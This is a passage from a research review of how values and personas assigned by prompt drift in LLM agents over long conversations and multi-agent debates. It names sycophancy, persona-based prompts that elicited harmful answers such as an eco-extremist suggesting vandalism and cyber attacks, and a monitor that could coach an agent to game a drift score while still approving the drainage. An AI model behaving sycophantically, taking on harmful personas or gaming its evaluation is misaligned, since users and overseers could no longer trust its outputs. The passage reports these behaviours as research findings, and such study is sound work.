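Here t is the current position in the text, s is the number of tokens in the prompt, and α(t,i) is the weight on token i. Any weight on a new message has to come from earlier text, and attention decay is the resulting fall in the prompt's share. If all tokens had equal weight, a 50-token prompt would have half of the total weight after 50 more tokens and 1% after 4,950 more.

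Attention heads don't weight all tokens equally. In one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues found that the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost flat while the model wrote its own message, then dropped sharply after the partner had spoken. Length alone would not produce this pattern. In their mathematical account, the model's own words stay within a narrow region of its internal space, close to the prompt, while the partner's words add new directions. The proof applies to a simplified transformer, and part of it treats the partner's words as random.

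Attention decay and drift occur together, but that doesn't show that the decay causes the drift. Li and colleagues therefore tried to restore the lost attention with a method called split-softmax, which raises the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and shrinks all other weights to compensate. With k at 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model then followed its prompt better but was somewhat less accurate on a test of general knowledge. This supports the idea that attention decay causes drift, but extra attention to the prompt might help even if something else had caused it.

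Two other explanations concern the direction of drift. One is sycophancy, which models can learn from ratings that often reward agreement. The other is a return to the trained default. A sycophantic agent prompted with ecological values would express them more strongly during a long conversation with a conservationist and less strongly during one with a builder. An agent returning to its default would end up expressing much the same values to both. Attention decay explains only why the prompt's influence weakens, so it is compatible with either outcome. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, accordingly treat sycophancy as something that may compound attention decay.

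### What a drift score can confuse

Most drift scores compare an agent with its earlier self. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, a system for generating long dialogues, question an agent about its concerns, emotions and motivations before a conversation and repeat the questions at intervals. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score at turn t is:

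Drift(t) = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

A₀ is the answer before the conversation, Aₜ is the answer at turn t, and E is the embedding. The cosine is close to 0 when two lists are unrelated and 1 when they point in the same direction, so a score of 0 means the measure detects no change.

A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the agent's values have changed. Suppose the ecological agent first says that the waders must keep their last breeding site, and 40 messages later says it would refuse the plan because the birds have nowhere else to nest. Both answers express the same value, but the different wording could raise the score. After a long exchange about flood walls, the agent might also mention them in its answer, which would raise the score even if its values stayed the same. The score might also be low when the agent has reversed its position, because "The waders need not keep their last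 breeding site" shares most of its words with the original answer.

A researcher can check for some of these errors. Asking the question several times before the conversation starts shows how much answers vary without it, and taking an agent with no assigned values through the same conversation shows the effect of the topic. Using decisions on which a utilitarian and an ecologist would disagree comes closer to measuring the value itself. The facts still have to stay fixed, because an agent that learns the waders have settled elsewhere may rightly change its ruling. Measuring how far an agent's answers have moved from its first ones also can't show whether the first ones were wrong.

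### The World Values Survey simulation

Atif and colleagues used the survey-based personas described earlier to examine agents' initial values separately from how those values later changed. They placed each of 1,238 agents at a low, middle or high position on two scales, based on the real respondent's answers to ten survey questions. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and family authority, to secular-rational ones, such as science and autonomy. The other runs from survival, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression, which includes tolerance, trust and creativity.

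The agents then discussed 15 claims about topics such as water limits for farmers, remote work and the retirement age. They talked in pairs from the same occupational group but different cultures. The 3,895 conversations averaged about ten turns, and a typical agent took part in six. After each conversation, a model summarised what had happened and how it might have affected each agent's values, and this summary became part of the agent's later prompts.

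An LLM judge, Gemini-3-Flash, rated each agent's values on five-point versions of the two scales, once for the first two conversations and once for the whole history. An agent counted as faithful under the strict rule only if it clearly leaned towards its assigned side. The lenient rule also accepted a balanced rating. Drift meant a change between the two ratings.

| Model | Faithful at the start (strict) | Faithful at the start (lenient) | Drift (strict) | Drift (lenient) |
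|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

At face value, more than half of the agents failed to express their assigned values from the outset, and hardly any changed afterwards. The drift figures need caution because the agents were constantly reminded of their values. Any chat model rereads its system prompt before each reply, but in an ordinary conversation the prompt sits at the top of an ever longer transcript. Atif and colleagues built a new prompt for every turn. It gave the agent's biography, values and communication style, then summaries of past discussions and the current exchange, and ended with fresh instructions to answer in line with the persona's values. It also told the agent that values are "deeply ingrained" and change only with time and repeated engagement.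 Replies were limited to 30 words, so a ten-turn exchange added only about 300 words. The repeated prompts and short exchanges leave little room for attention to the assigned values to decay, and the prompt's wording partly amounts to an instruction not to drift.

The scoring also favours low drift. The rating for the whole history includes the first two conversations, which dilutes any later change. The judge gives both ratings in a single reply, so it can easily repeat a label. If it mislabels a faithful agent at the start, the agent counts as a failure there, but if it repeats the wrong label for the whole history, the agent is scored as having no drift.

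Such errors are probably common. On 40 conversations, the judge's agreement with two human annotators was 0.41 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Its agreement was 0.67 with one annotator alone and 0.35 with the other. Another judge, GPT-5.2, scored only 0.10. Atif and colleagues treat their percentages as approximate and put more weight on the contrast between frequent early failure and rare drift. But that contrast depends on the same judge, and the design of the test probably enlarges it.

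The early failures are systematic. In all three models, agents with a persuasive communication style had three to five times the odds of being unfaithful. Atif and colleagues suspect that an instruction to persuade triggers a general habit of arguing well, which competes with the assigned values.

In an ablation, which removes one component to see what it contributes, the researchers ran 82 agents with their values but no demographic details. Strict faithfulness was 71% for GPT-4o, 68.3% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. Biographical detail may therefore interfere with values that the prompt states outright. But the researchers compared these figures with those for all 1,238 agents, who had a different mix of values. The 82 agents were spread evenly over the nine combinations of positions, so about one in nine had middle positions on both scales, compared with one in five in the full sample.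 Middle positions are hard to score as faithful under a rule that requires a clear lean. Comparing the same 82 agents with and without their biographies would remove this problem. Strict drift was slightly higher in the ablation, at 3.7%, 4.9% and 8.5%, but these figures represent only three, four and seven agents.

Moderate profiles were the least well preserved over the whole simulation. The prompts assigned middle positions on both scales to 19.8% of agents, but in the final ratings only 13.0% of GPT-4o agents, 7.7% of Gemini agents and 6.6% of Gemma agents held them. The share of agents that were both traditional and survival-oriented rose from 10.3% to 18.4%, 37.2% and 39.2%, respectively. Since few agents changed after their first two conversations, most of this shift must have been there from the start.

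The topics may have contributed, because anyone who discusses unemployment benefits or crop prices will talk about economic security, which the judge may classify as a survival orientation. A moderate who has to respond to a claim also tends to take a side. Without demographic details, GPT-4o kept its share of moderates, but the other two models still lost many of theirs. In a simulated hearing about the marsh, the missing moderates might be the residents most willing to compromise.

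### Longer dialogues without reminders

Studies that leave the persona prompt at the top of the transcript find much more drift. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, for over 100 rounds. In half of the dialogues, the user asked the character scripted questions about itself, and in the other half the user asked for practical help, such as a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and added the same test questions at each, so they could measure the effect of length without running a new dialogue for every question.

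The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, and declined faster in the practical dialogues. Scores on a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model without a persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished the character's answers from the model's ordinary ones fell by 41%. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first answered a question about how to hurt someone but refused after 102 rounds. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

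These results support the explanation that models return to their default behaviour, because the researchers compared each persona directly with the model's behaviour without one. The difference between practical and personal dialogues remained after they controlled for the number of tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation. Sycophancy is harder to rule out, since a user who asks for a travel plan is in effect asking for an ordinary assistant.

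A neutral partner provides a better test of sycophancy. In *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026), the partner asked simple questions and offered no opinions during 18-turn conversations. The researchers assigned different levels of ADHD symptoms to seven models, including GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They chose ADHD because it departs from what is typical in training data, which should expose any tendency towards average or agreeable answers. They measured the symptoms with a clinical questionnaire that has matching forms for the person and an observer.

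The agents' descriptions of themselves hardly changed. On a 36-point scale, agents with the high-symptom persona scored themselves at 28.2 after six turns and 28.4 after 18. Over the same period, three LLM judges' ratings of their conversation fell from 17.5 to 14.0. The ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 and 1.6 for Claude. Agreement with the partner can't explain the drop, because the partner expressed no views.

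If values behave the same way, the ecological agent could still say, when asked directly, that it puts nature first, even as it mentions nature less and less in the hearing. Its prompt contains the answer to the direct question. A study that used only questionnaires would then miss the drift.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues list other possible causes for the fall in the judges' ratings. The conversation may have moved to topics that gave the symptoms fewer chances to appear, and judges may rate a long transcript differently from a short one. Leins and colleagues avoided the second problem by having judges rate separate blocks of four messages. Agents in their control group, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, received no reminders. The group's average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a 54-point scale over 28 messages, half of them from the agent.

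About eight of those 20 points disappeared between the first block and the second, perhaps partly because a student who has just described a chaotic school day has less left to report. Leins and colleagues had no conversations with real students for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the decline would also occur in those.

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| Study | Conversation partner | Length | What researchers measured | Reminders of the persona |
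|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Copy of the model with its own prompt | 8 rounds | Obedience to the prompt | None |
| Kovač and colleagues | Copy of the model playing a user | Up to 43 messages | Order of characters on each value | None |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Scripted user | Over 100 rounds | Character, personality and task performance | None |
| Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues | Neutral listener | 18 turns | Self-description and visible symptoms | None |
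| Leins and colleagues, control group | Attentive friend | 28 messages | Visible symptoms | None |
| Atif and colleagues | Agent from another culture | About six conversations of ten turns | Side taken on two value scales | At every turn |

The reminders are the most obvious reason for the low drift in the survey simulation, but there may be others. The simulation's measure is coarse, since an agent can express a value much less often and still take the same side. Its agents also spent every conversation arguing about values, which may have sustained their personas as personal questions did for the fictional characters. An assigned value would probably weaken more during practical work on drafts and summaries. Only Kovač and colleagues and Atif and colleagues measured values, and neither group assigned a utilitarian or ecological orientation.

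### Reminders and other remedies

Leins and colleagues tested how much reminders help, using 1,200 conversations across six conditions. One kind of reminder told the agent in two sentences to remember its persona, and another repeated the whole persona prompt. The researchers sent each kind either on a fixed schedule of three reminders or whenever an agent's rating had moved by a little over four points from its first block. In a further method, a second model monitored the agent by comparing its current ratings on 18 symptoms with those from the first block. It then wrote a short correction for the current situation, such as an instruction to show more restlessness. The agent saw each message only while writing its next reply.

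| Reminder | Timing | Reduction in the rate of decline | Final rating (out of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 7.6 |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Two sentences | When ratings moved | 27% | 10.6 |
| Whole persona prompt | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Whole persona prompt | When ratings moved | 38% | 12.9 |
| Specific correction | When ratings moved | 87% | 18.9 |

All the groups started between 26 and 28 points, and no method stopped the decline entirely. The percentages cover only the period after the second block, when reminders could first take effect. The specific corrections slowed the decline by 87% in that period, but agents still ended almost eight points below their starting level because most of the loss came before the first correction.

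Sending reminders only after a sign of drift had no clear benefit over a fixed schedule, although it usually led to more reminders. Repeating the whole prompt worked somewhat better than a two-sentence reminder. The effects faded quickly. From one block to the next, the average rating fell by half a point with the short reminder, rose by almost a point with the full prompt, and fell by about five points with no reminder, though the last figure includes the steep early decline. Sending five reminders on a fixed schedule instead of three improved the overall result only slightly.

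Part of the gain from the specific corrections may come from coaching the agent for the test, because the monitor received the agent's scores on the same 18 symptoms that made up the final rating. For example, a monitor might notice that the ecological agent no longer mentions the waders and tell it to mention them. The agent could then do so in every message and still approve the drainage.

The corrections also aimed to return the agent to its behaviour in the first block, whether or not that behaviour fitted the persona. If half of all agents start with the wrong values, as Atif and colleagues found, this method would preserve the error. Leins and colleagues warn that stability isn't the same as validity. The authority would therefore need to check the agent's first rulings against the prompt before using them as a standard.

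Repeating the prompt also helped in the experiments by Li and colleagues. At settings that reduced the model's general knowledge by about the same amount, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repetition better later, though the repeated text took up much of the space available for the conversation. Split-softmax requires access to the model's internal calculations, so developers who use a commercial model through an API can't apply it.

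Some apparent drift comes from the software that connects two agents. Each message is one agent's output and the other's input, so if both receive the transcript with the same labels, an agent may lose track of which character it is playing. Luo and Laban store the actual speaker of every message and relabel the history for each agent, marking messages as its own or its partner's. They tested this with 50 personas, each in three conversations of up to 20 messages. The relabelled history produced less drift than an ordinary transcript in all three models they used. The effect was especially large for GPT-4o-mini's answers about emotions, where drift fell by 0.75 standard deviations. Human reviewers also found that agents stopped echoing their partners. The fix takes little effort, but it addresses confusion about who is speaking, which is less likely when a single agent talks to a planning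 officer.

Training can also make a model better at keeping whatever persona it is given. Leins and colleagues cite work by Marwa Abdulhai and others, who cut inconsistency by more than 55% by rewarding models for staying consistent over many turns. This method leaves the choice of persona to the prompt, unlike training ecological concern into the weights.

### When the default persona is made more stable

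Developers also worry about drift in the opposite direction, away from the model's trained default. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Assistant Axis* by examining the activations of three open models, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each model answered 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and again as its default persona. The researchers averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the default. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how closely the model's current persona resembles its default.

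Simulated users then talked for up to 15 turns with models that had no system prompt. The models stayed near their default during coding and writing tasks, but moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position, which suggests that the current request matters more than any gradual drift over the conversation.

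This fits the results for fictional characters. Practical requests keep a model close to its default and also move an assigned character back towards it. The ecological agent at the hearing may therefore be most likely to drift from its assigned values during routine work, such as checking a budget, when nobody is challenging them.

To keep models near their default, Lu and colleagues use activation capping, which changes the activations at several layers of the network whenever they fall too low on the axis:

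h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1, τ is 5 and the current position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5. At a position of 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. The researchers tested the method on prompts that try to elicit harmful answers by assigning a persona. The method cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

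Value prompts face a difficulty here because they assign personas, and those harmful personas were assigned too. In a related experiment, researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B to be an eco-extremist who promotes violence and asked it about disrupting businesses that damage the environment. It suggested vandalism and cyber attacks. When they pushed its activations towards the Assistant end of the axis, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators instead. That answer is better, but the push moves the model towards its default persona whether the assigned persona is dangerous or merely unusual.

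How much capping would affect an ecological agent probably depends on the role its prompt assigns. Roles such as consultant, reviewer and evaluator are close to the default, so a planning adviser who ranks species above income might be largely unaffected. An agent that speaks as the marsh would be much further from the default, among the ghosts and other non-human characters, and capping might replace its voice with that of a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues did not test prompts that assign a value ranking. A direct test would give the same agent the marsh file with and without capping and compare its rulings.

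Steering a model away from its default persona can strengthen an assigned one, but it has drawbacks. When Lu and colleagues tried this, the models took on their roles more fully, and some invented a birthplace or years of professional experience. The models also became slightly more willing to give harmful answers, and under stronger steering they often lapsed into mystical or theatrical prose.

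## What happens to assigned values when agents influence one another?

At the hearing on the marsh, the authority might have a utilitarian agent argue with its ecological one. A long conversation with a neutral partner mainly tests whether a value prompt weakens as the conversation adds text. An opponent also supplies arguments for a different ranking, examples of agents that do well by following other values, and pressure to agree. The opponent's messages enter the ecological agent's context alongside its value prompt, and the model draws on both when it writes its next reply, so one message can change a ruling before the prompt's influence has weakened.

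Few agents in the World Values Survey simulation changed sides after their discussions, but their prompts restated their values at every turn. Agents shifted much more in experiments that put them under stronger pressure.

### Learning from an agent that does well

Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, tested how agents influence others by example. Seven GPT-4o agents live for 30 days in a valley with little food. Prompts make some of them purely selfish and others moral towards relatives, towards agents who reciprocate, or towards everyone. An eighth agent, Elder Yuri, shares food and forms alliances.

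Each day, the agents go through a loop of four stages. They plan, then take one action, such as gathering food, sharing it, forming an alliance, over-exploiting a resource or robbing someone. Next they observe, by reading a public digest of what everyone did, and rate the role model. Finally they reflect on why the day's actions turned out as they did, and write new numbers for how much they value each kind of behaviour, from −1 to 1. The researchers combine these numbers:

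Score = (V_alliance + V_sharing) − (V_exploitation + V_robbery)

The score runs from −4 to 4. Yuri starts at 3.6, and the standard settings for a follower give −0.7. Liao and colleagues call it a social value orientation score, but it is a sum of ratings, not the angle that Lin and colleagues use.

In the first of four games, Yuri cooperated throughout, and the selfish agents' average score rose from −0.16 in the first five days to 0.88 in the last five, close to the other followers' 0.90. In the second game, the researchers turned Yuri into a robber on day 15 and announced the change. The selfish agents' scores then fell below zero and mostly stayed there, while the other followers' scores stayed positive. The third game added a rival, Warlord Korg, and both groups ended up less cooperative than with Yuri alone. The fourth game had no role model, only a prophecy that a randomly chosen follower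 would lead the tribe. In one run, the other agents' average rating of this follower rose from about 7 to over 9.5 out of 10, and one selfish agent's score rose from −0.6 to 3.2.

Ablations of the first game help to explain why the selfish agents changed.

| Condition | Selfish agents' score, days 1–5 | Days 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Yuri's cooperation succeeds | −0.16 | 0.88 |
| Yuri's cooperation always fails | −0.65 | −0.60 |
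| Followers learn that they can't match his success | −0.71 | −0.21 |
| No daily reflection | −0.61 | −0.06 |

The selfish agents hardly changed when cooperation failed, so they seem to have copied what worked. Liao and colleagues put more weight on the explanation that agents conformed out of a sense of identity, but this ablation fits strategic imitation better. The agents also had poor grounds for copying Yuri, whose prosperity owed little to his generosity. He began with 396 health points, while each follower began with 24. The last ablation is harder to interpret, because agents also revise their numbers during reflection.

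The selfish agents may have kept their assigned goal throughout, and much of their apparent change in values could be a change in how they pursued it. One praised Yuri's alliances because they suited its "goal of resource acquisition and survival". The score counts a liking for alliances as prosocial whatever the motive. Exploitation and robbery fell by about 65% over the 30 days, but selfish agents still shared almost no food, since sharing would have left them with less.

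### How far one agent's values spread

In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) prompt some agents to hold particular values and measure how far those values spread to other agents. They take 56 values from a Schwartz questionnaire and write ten yes–no questions for each, such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities in society. An LLM judge scores each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorses the value. To perturb an agent, they search automatically for a prompt that pushes its score as close as possible to 0 or 10. One such prompt describes an agent that "very much dislikes Equality".

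A target agent then reads five other agents' answers, some of them perturbed, before it gives its own. Repeating this with stronger and weaker perturbations gives a line:

y = βx̄ + c

Here x̄ is the average score of the answers the target agent reads, y is the score of its own answer, and c is a constant. The slope β, which the researchers call susceptibility, is 0 for an agent that ignores the others and 1 for an agent whose score changes by as much as their average does. With a β of 0.5, lowering the others' average from 8 to 4 lowers the target's score by 2.

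Average β ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma-3-27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41. In Qwen3-8B, universalism (0.42) and benevolence (0.47) moved less than tradition (0.68) and stimulation (0.70). The lower figure for universalism is mildly encouraging for utilitarian and ecological prompts, which both draw on that value. But the target agents had no assigned values, so β measures how easily a model's defaults move. Values assigned by a prompt, such as putting nature first, might move more or less easily than those defaults.

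Telling the target to prioritise its own stance generally lowered β, while telling it to respect the others' views raised it. A sentence about independence is therefore a simple defence against influence, though it could also make an agent ignore good arguments. Varied answers from agents assigned different countries and specialities had more influence than near-identical answers with about the same average score. People sensibly give more weight to independent witnesses too, but these answers varied only because of a sentence in each agent's prompt.

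For whole networks, Liu and colleagues divide the average change in the final answers by the size of the change at the perturbed agent. If that agent moves from 4 to 9 and the final answer moves from 4 to 5, the result is 1/5, or 0.2. The average result ranged from 0.11 in a tree-shaped network to 0.21 in a mesh, with a simple chain at 0.16. A perturbed agent had the most effect when it was central or when many of the final answers depended on it. It had less effect when it also read answers from many unperturbed agents, which diluted the planted value. At the hearing, a biased agent that summarises the evidence for everyone would therefore be a greater risk than a biased witness.

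Liu and colleagues also tested a writing team in which a planner outlines an essay, a drafter writes it and a reviser polishes it. They told only the planner to value detachment from worldly concerns. On a seven-point scale, the outline and the draft scored 7.00 for detachment and the final essay 6.89, compared with 3.00 at every stage without the instruction. An instruction to value national security spread just as completely. However, the researchers had picked two highly susceptible values, and scores at the top of a scale can hide some weakening. They also told the reviser not to add new claims. Because the drafter's job is to follow the outline, the essay can express a value that neither the drafter nor the reviser has adopted.

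### Who speaks first, and to whom

The debate protocol, which sets who sees whose answer and when, can matter as much as the arguments. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. In parallel debates, two models each gave a verdict before seeing the other's, then could revise it over up to four rounds. In sequential debates, the second model read the first one's verdict and reasons before giving its own.

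How often GPT-4.1 adopted Claude's verdict depended on the debate protocol. In parallel debates, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of disputes, while Claude changed its own in 28.2%. But when Claude spoke first in a sequential debate, GPT-4.1 agreed at once almost 90% of the time, compared with 66% when the two answered independently. GPT-4.1 met the same kind of argument from the same partner in both settings, so having already given a verdict probably mattered more than the quality of the argument. Claude showed the reverse pattern. When it spoke second, it agreed with GPT-4.1 at once in only about 40% of disputes, less often than when it hadn't seen GPT-4.1's answer. The authority could limit such effects by having each agent record a ruling before the discussion starts.

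Another model then identified up to five values in each explanation. The overlap between two models' values rose by 30% to 60% when they started out disagreeing and later reached a consensus, and by 6% to 17% when they never agreed. Agreement on values may have produced the consensus, but the overlap may also have risen because a model that adopts a verdict tends to adopt the reasons for it. The effect of a value prompt supports the second explanation, since telling the models to emphasise empathy and understanding made them invoke that value 20% to 40% more but hardly changed how often they revised their verdicts.

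A model's own habits also affect long exchanges. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, assigning one agent to support a statement and the other to oppose it. When both agents ran on the same model, their replies settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call such an end point an attractor. They cite an extreme case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely, usually drifted from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to strings of symbols.

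When two different models debated, each usually moved part of the way towards the other's attractor, the point where a model ends up when it debates its own copy. Ko and Geiping measured this movement on the embeddings of the final replies, using a scale from 0 (the model ends at its own attractor) to 1 (it ends at its partner's). Claude Haiku 4.5 moved least, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano most, at 0.67. Much of the influence was on style; Claude's partners, for example, began to comment on the conversation itself.

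How well agents kept their assigned positions varied by model. After every turn, each agent rated its own stance from 1 to 5. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral from either side, and GPT models assigned to oppose a statement could end up more supportive of it. Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned towards support in a control condition that assigned no sides, so its stability may reflect its default stance more than its assigned role.

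### Bargaining over hospital care

Debates about scarce resources test utilitarian agents more directly. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), two agents running on Llama 3.3 or Qwen 2.5 spend three rounds debating how to divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, drugs, nursing hours and operations among eight patients. One agent follows an ethical framework. The other either has no framework or is told to disadvantage patients based on traits such as age, race and income.

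The aligned agent's framework came from a prompt and from retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context. The agent could draw on texts about its framework, while the partner without a framework had none. The passages may have reminded the agent of its values and supplied it with arguments, and the results don't separate these effects from the effect of the prompt.

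The researchers score utilitarian performance by multiplying each patient's chance of survival by the share of their needs that the plan meets, then adding the results. A patient with a 0.8 chance of survival who gets three of the four things they need adds 0.6. The table gives the average utilitarian score of each agent's final plan. The Rawlsian agent aims to help whoever is worst off, and the prioritarian agent gives extra weight to disadvantaged people.

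| Framework | Aligned agent, neutral partner | Neutral partner | Aligned agent, biased partner | Biased partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 5.17 | 5.05 | 5.12 | 4.77 |
| Egalitarian | 5.11 | 4.95 | 5.04 | 4.60 |
| Rawlsian | 4.94 | 4.69 | 4.85 | 4.27 |
| Prioritarian | 5.54 | 5.45 | 5.50 | 5.23 |
| Care ethics | 5.40 | 5.19 | 5.30 | 4.71 |

The utilitarian agent's score was only about 1% lower with a biased partner than with a neutral one. The Rawlsian agent's score fell further on its own measure, the share of needs met for the worst-served patient, from 0.67 to 0.59. Its biased partner finished at 0.06, so most of the bias remained after the debate.

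The aligned agents seem to have influenced their partners. The neutral partner had the same instructions in every row, yet its scores rank the five frameworks in the same order as the aligned agent's. The biased partner's order almost matches the aligned agent's too. This evidence is indirect because it compares final plans across debates rather than each agent's last plan with its first.

Chaki and colleagues argue that debate can produce a fairer result than either agent would reach alone. These scores don't establish that, because the two final plans were scored separately and the aligned agent's plan is better in every row. The figures also need caution. The researchers say they drew survival chances evenly between 0 and 1, so the total for eight patients should average about 4 even if a plan met every need, but every score in the table is higher.

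The utilitarian agent also scored lower than the prioritarian agent on the utilitarian measure. Chaki and colleagues suspect that the models lean towards prioritarian views by default. The measure may also contribute to the result, because it counts a need as met if the patient gets any amount of help. One hour of nursing scores as much as twenty, which favors plans that spread resources thinly.

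### When the value mix changes the group

An agent can keep its assigned values and still behave differently because of the agents around it. Zhang and colleagues studied this in CIVA, their community of 25 GPT-4o agents, by changing how many agents held a value. They gave 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the agents prompts that either stated the value throughout the day, for example with an instruction to prioritise benevolence, or played it down. Besides working, agents can give resources away, attack one another or spend resources to create a new agent. They disappear if they run out of resources or are successfully attacked.

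Zhang and colleagues call a value critical if changing it alters the community's long-term course. Their main measure is the average population as a share of the starting population. When they changed a value in all the agents, playing down benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly. Stressing power or stimulation kept the population low, while playing down tradition raised it. Changing conformity made almost no difference.

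Collapse here means that residents disappear, not that they abandon their values. The researchers estimated the population at which the community is stable and the smaller population below which it tends to keep shrinking. The gap between the two was 19.0 residents with no value prompts and 5.4 when prompts played down benevolence. Losing six residents could therefore start a collapse in the low-benevolence community that the one without value prompts would easily avoid.

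Playing down benevolence changed the population abruptly once it was done to about a quarter of the agents, while stressing power had its sharpest effect at about three quarters, so the effects were not proportional to the number of agents. These thresholds are known only roughly because the share of agents varied in steps of 25 percentage points, and the scarcity of resources makes cooperation unusually important. The ranking of values also depends on which outcome is measured. For example, stressing tradition made agents more cooperative and their wealth more equal, but fewer of them survived.

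CIVA's prompts keep each agent's values fixed, so it doesn't test whether agents change one another's values. But it shows why a change in behaviour is weak evidence of a change in values. A benevolent agent that stops giving to neighbours who attack it may care about others as much as before.

### Persuasion or failure

Whether a change of values counts as a failure depends on what the agent is for. If the authority appoints the ecological agent to speak for the marsh, the agent should keep its ranking even when it loses the argument, as a lawyer keeps representing a client. In a deliberation system such as the one in *Learning to Negotiate*, an agent that never changed its position would defeat the purpose. An agent that represents a particular resident should be about as easy to persuade as that resident.

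Whether an agent's change of position is a failure also depends on what prompted it. If the utilitarian agent produces a survey showing that the waders have bred for three years at a second site in the region, the ecological agent can drop its objection about the last breeding site without changing its values. If it drops the objection after hearing only that five other agents want the homes, it does so without any new evidence about the birds. Sakamoto and colleagues' finding that agents trust those with similar values suggests a subtler failure, in which an agent accepts a weak claim because it comes from an agent that shares its values.

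To separate the effect of reasons from that of pressure, a control condition has to remove the reasons and keep the pressure. Liu and colleagues came close to this with agents that expressed themselves very confidently but had no instruction about values. Across ten values, the target's score varied by an average of 1.9 points with these agents, compared with 6.1 points when the others argued for or against the value. They attribute the difference, about 68% of the movement, to value content. But an answer with value content contains a conclusion as well as any reasons for it, so the target may have just copied the conclusion.

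In the marsh case, the authority could run the same hearing with four versions of the utilitarian agent's message, equal in length and confidence. In the first, the agent cites the second breeding site. In the second, it demands approval without giving a reason. In the third, it cites a breeding site that the same plan would drain, which gives no reason for approval. The fourth is neutral, to reveal any drift that would have happened anyway. If the agent making the ruling responds to reasons, it should change its ruling only after the first message. If the second and third messages work just as well, that agent is giving way to pressure.

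The authority could then give the agent another file in the same conversation, containing a plan for a different marsh with no second site. An agent that has only updated its factual beliefs would reject the plan. If the agent approves it, the agent has probably stopped following the ranking in its prompt, even if the argument that started the change was good.

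## Do prompted values reproduce the preferences of real people?

An agent that stands in for a resident at the hearing should decide as that resident would. Researchers have tested this resemblance against several standards. One is whether a simulated group gives the same average answers as a real one, which the comparison of models with German survey respondents measured. Another is whether the group's values are related to each other as they are in people, so that agents who care more about nature care less about wealth. A third is whether those values lead to the same behaviour as they do in people. The most demanding standard is whether each agent makes the same choices as the person it represents.

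A simulation can meet the first three standards but fail the last. Suppose four residents rate the importance of nature and wealth from 1 to 6, and each opposes the drainage if they rate nature higher than wealth.

| Resident | Real ratings (nature, wealth) | Simulation A | Simulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 6, 2 | 6, 6 | 2, 6 |
| Ben | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Carla | 3, 5 | 3, 3 | 5, 3 |
| David | 2, 6 | 2, 2 | 6, 2 |

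Both values average 4 in every column, but the correlation between them is −1 among the real residents and +1 in simulation A. Simulation B reproduces the real averages, correlation and relationship between values and votes. It also predicts the overall result, two votes on each side, but gets every resident's vote wrong.

### The human circle of values

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, tested the first two standards. They gave six models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. Three others told the model to answer as someone with a given name, someone with a given age, gender, job and hobby, or a character it had invented. The fifth, the Value Anchor prompt, told it to answer as a person who puts one value first, such as "protecting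 the natural environment from destruction or pollution". The human data came from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups.

Most combinations of model and prompt reproduced the average human ranking of values well. The models generally ranked benevolence high and power low, as people do, and many of the rank correlations with the human order exceeded 0.8.

The researchers compared the relations between values by drawing a map for each set of answers, with strongly correlated values close together. Human answers produce roughly the circle that Schwartz described. The researchers then rotated each model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible and added up the remaining squared distances. The table shows the range of this sum across models and sampling settings, where zero is a perfect match.

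| Prompt | Distance from the human map |
|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42–0.92 |
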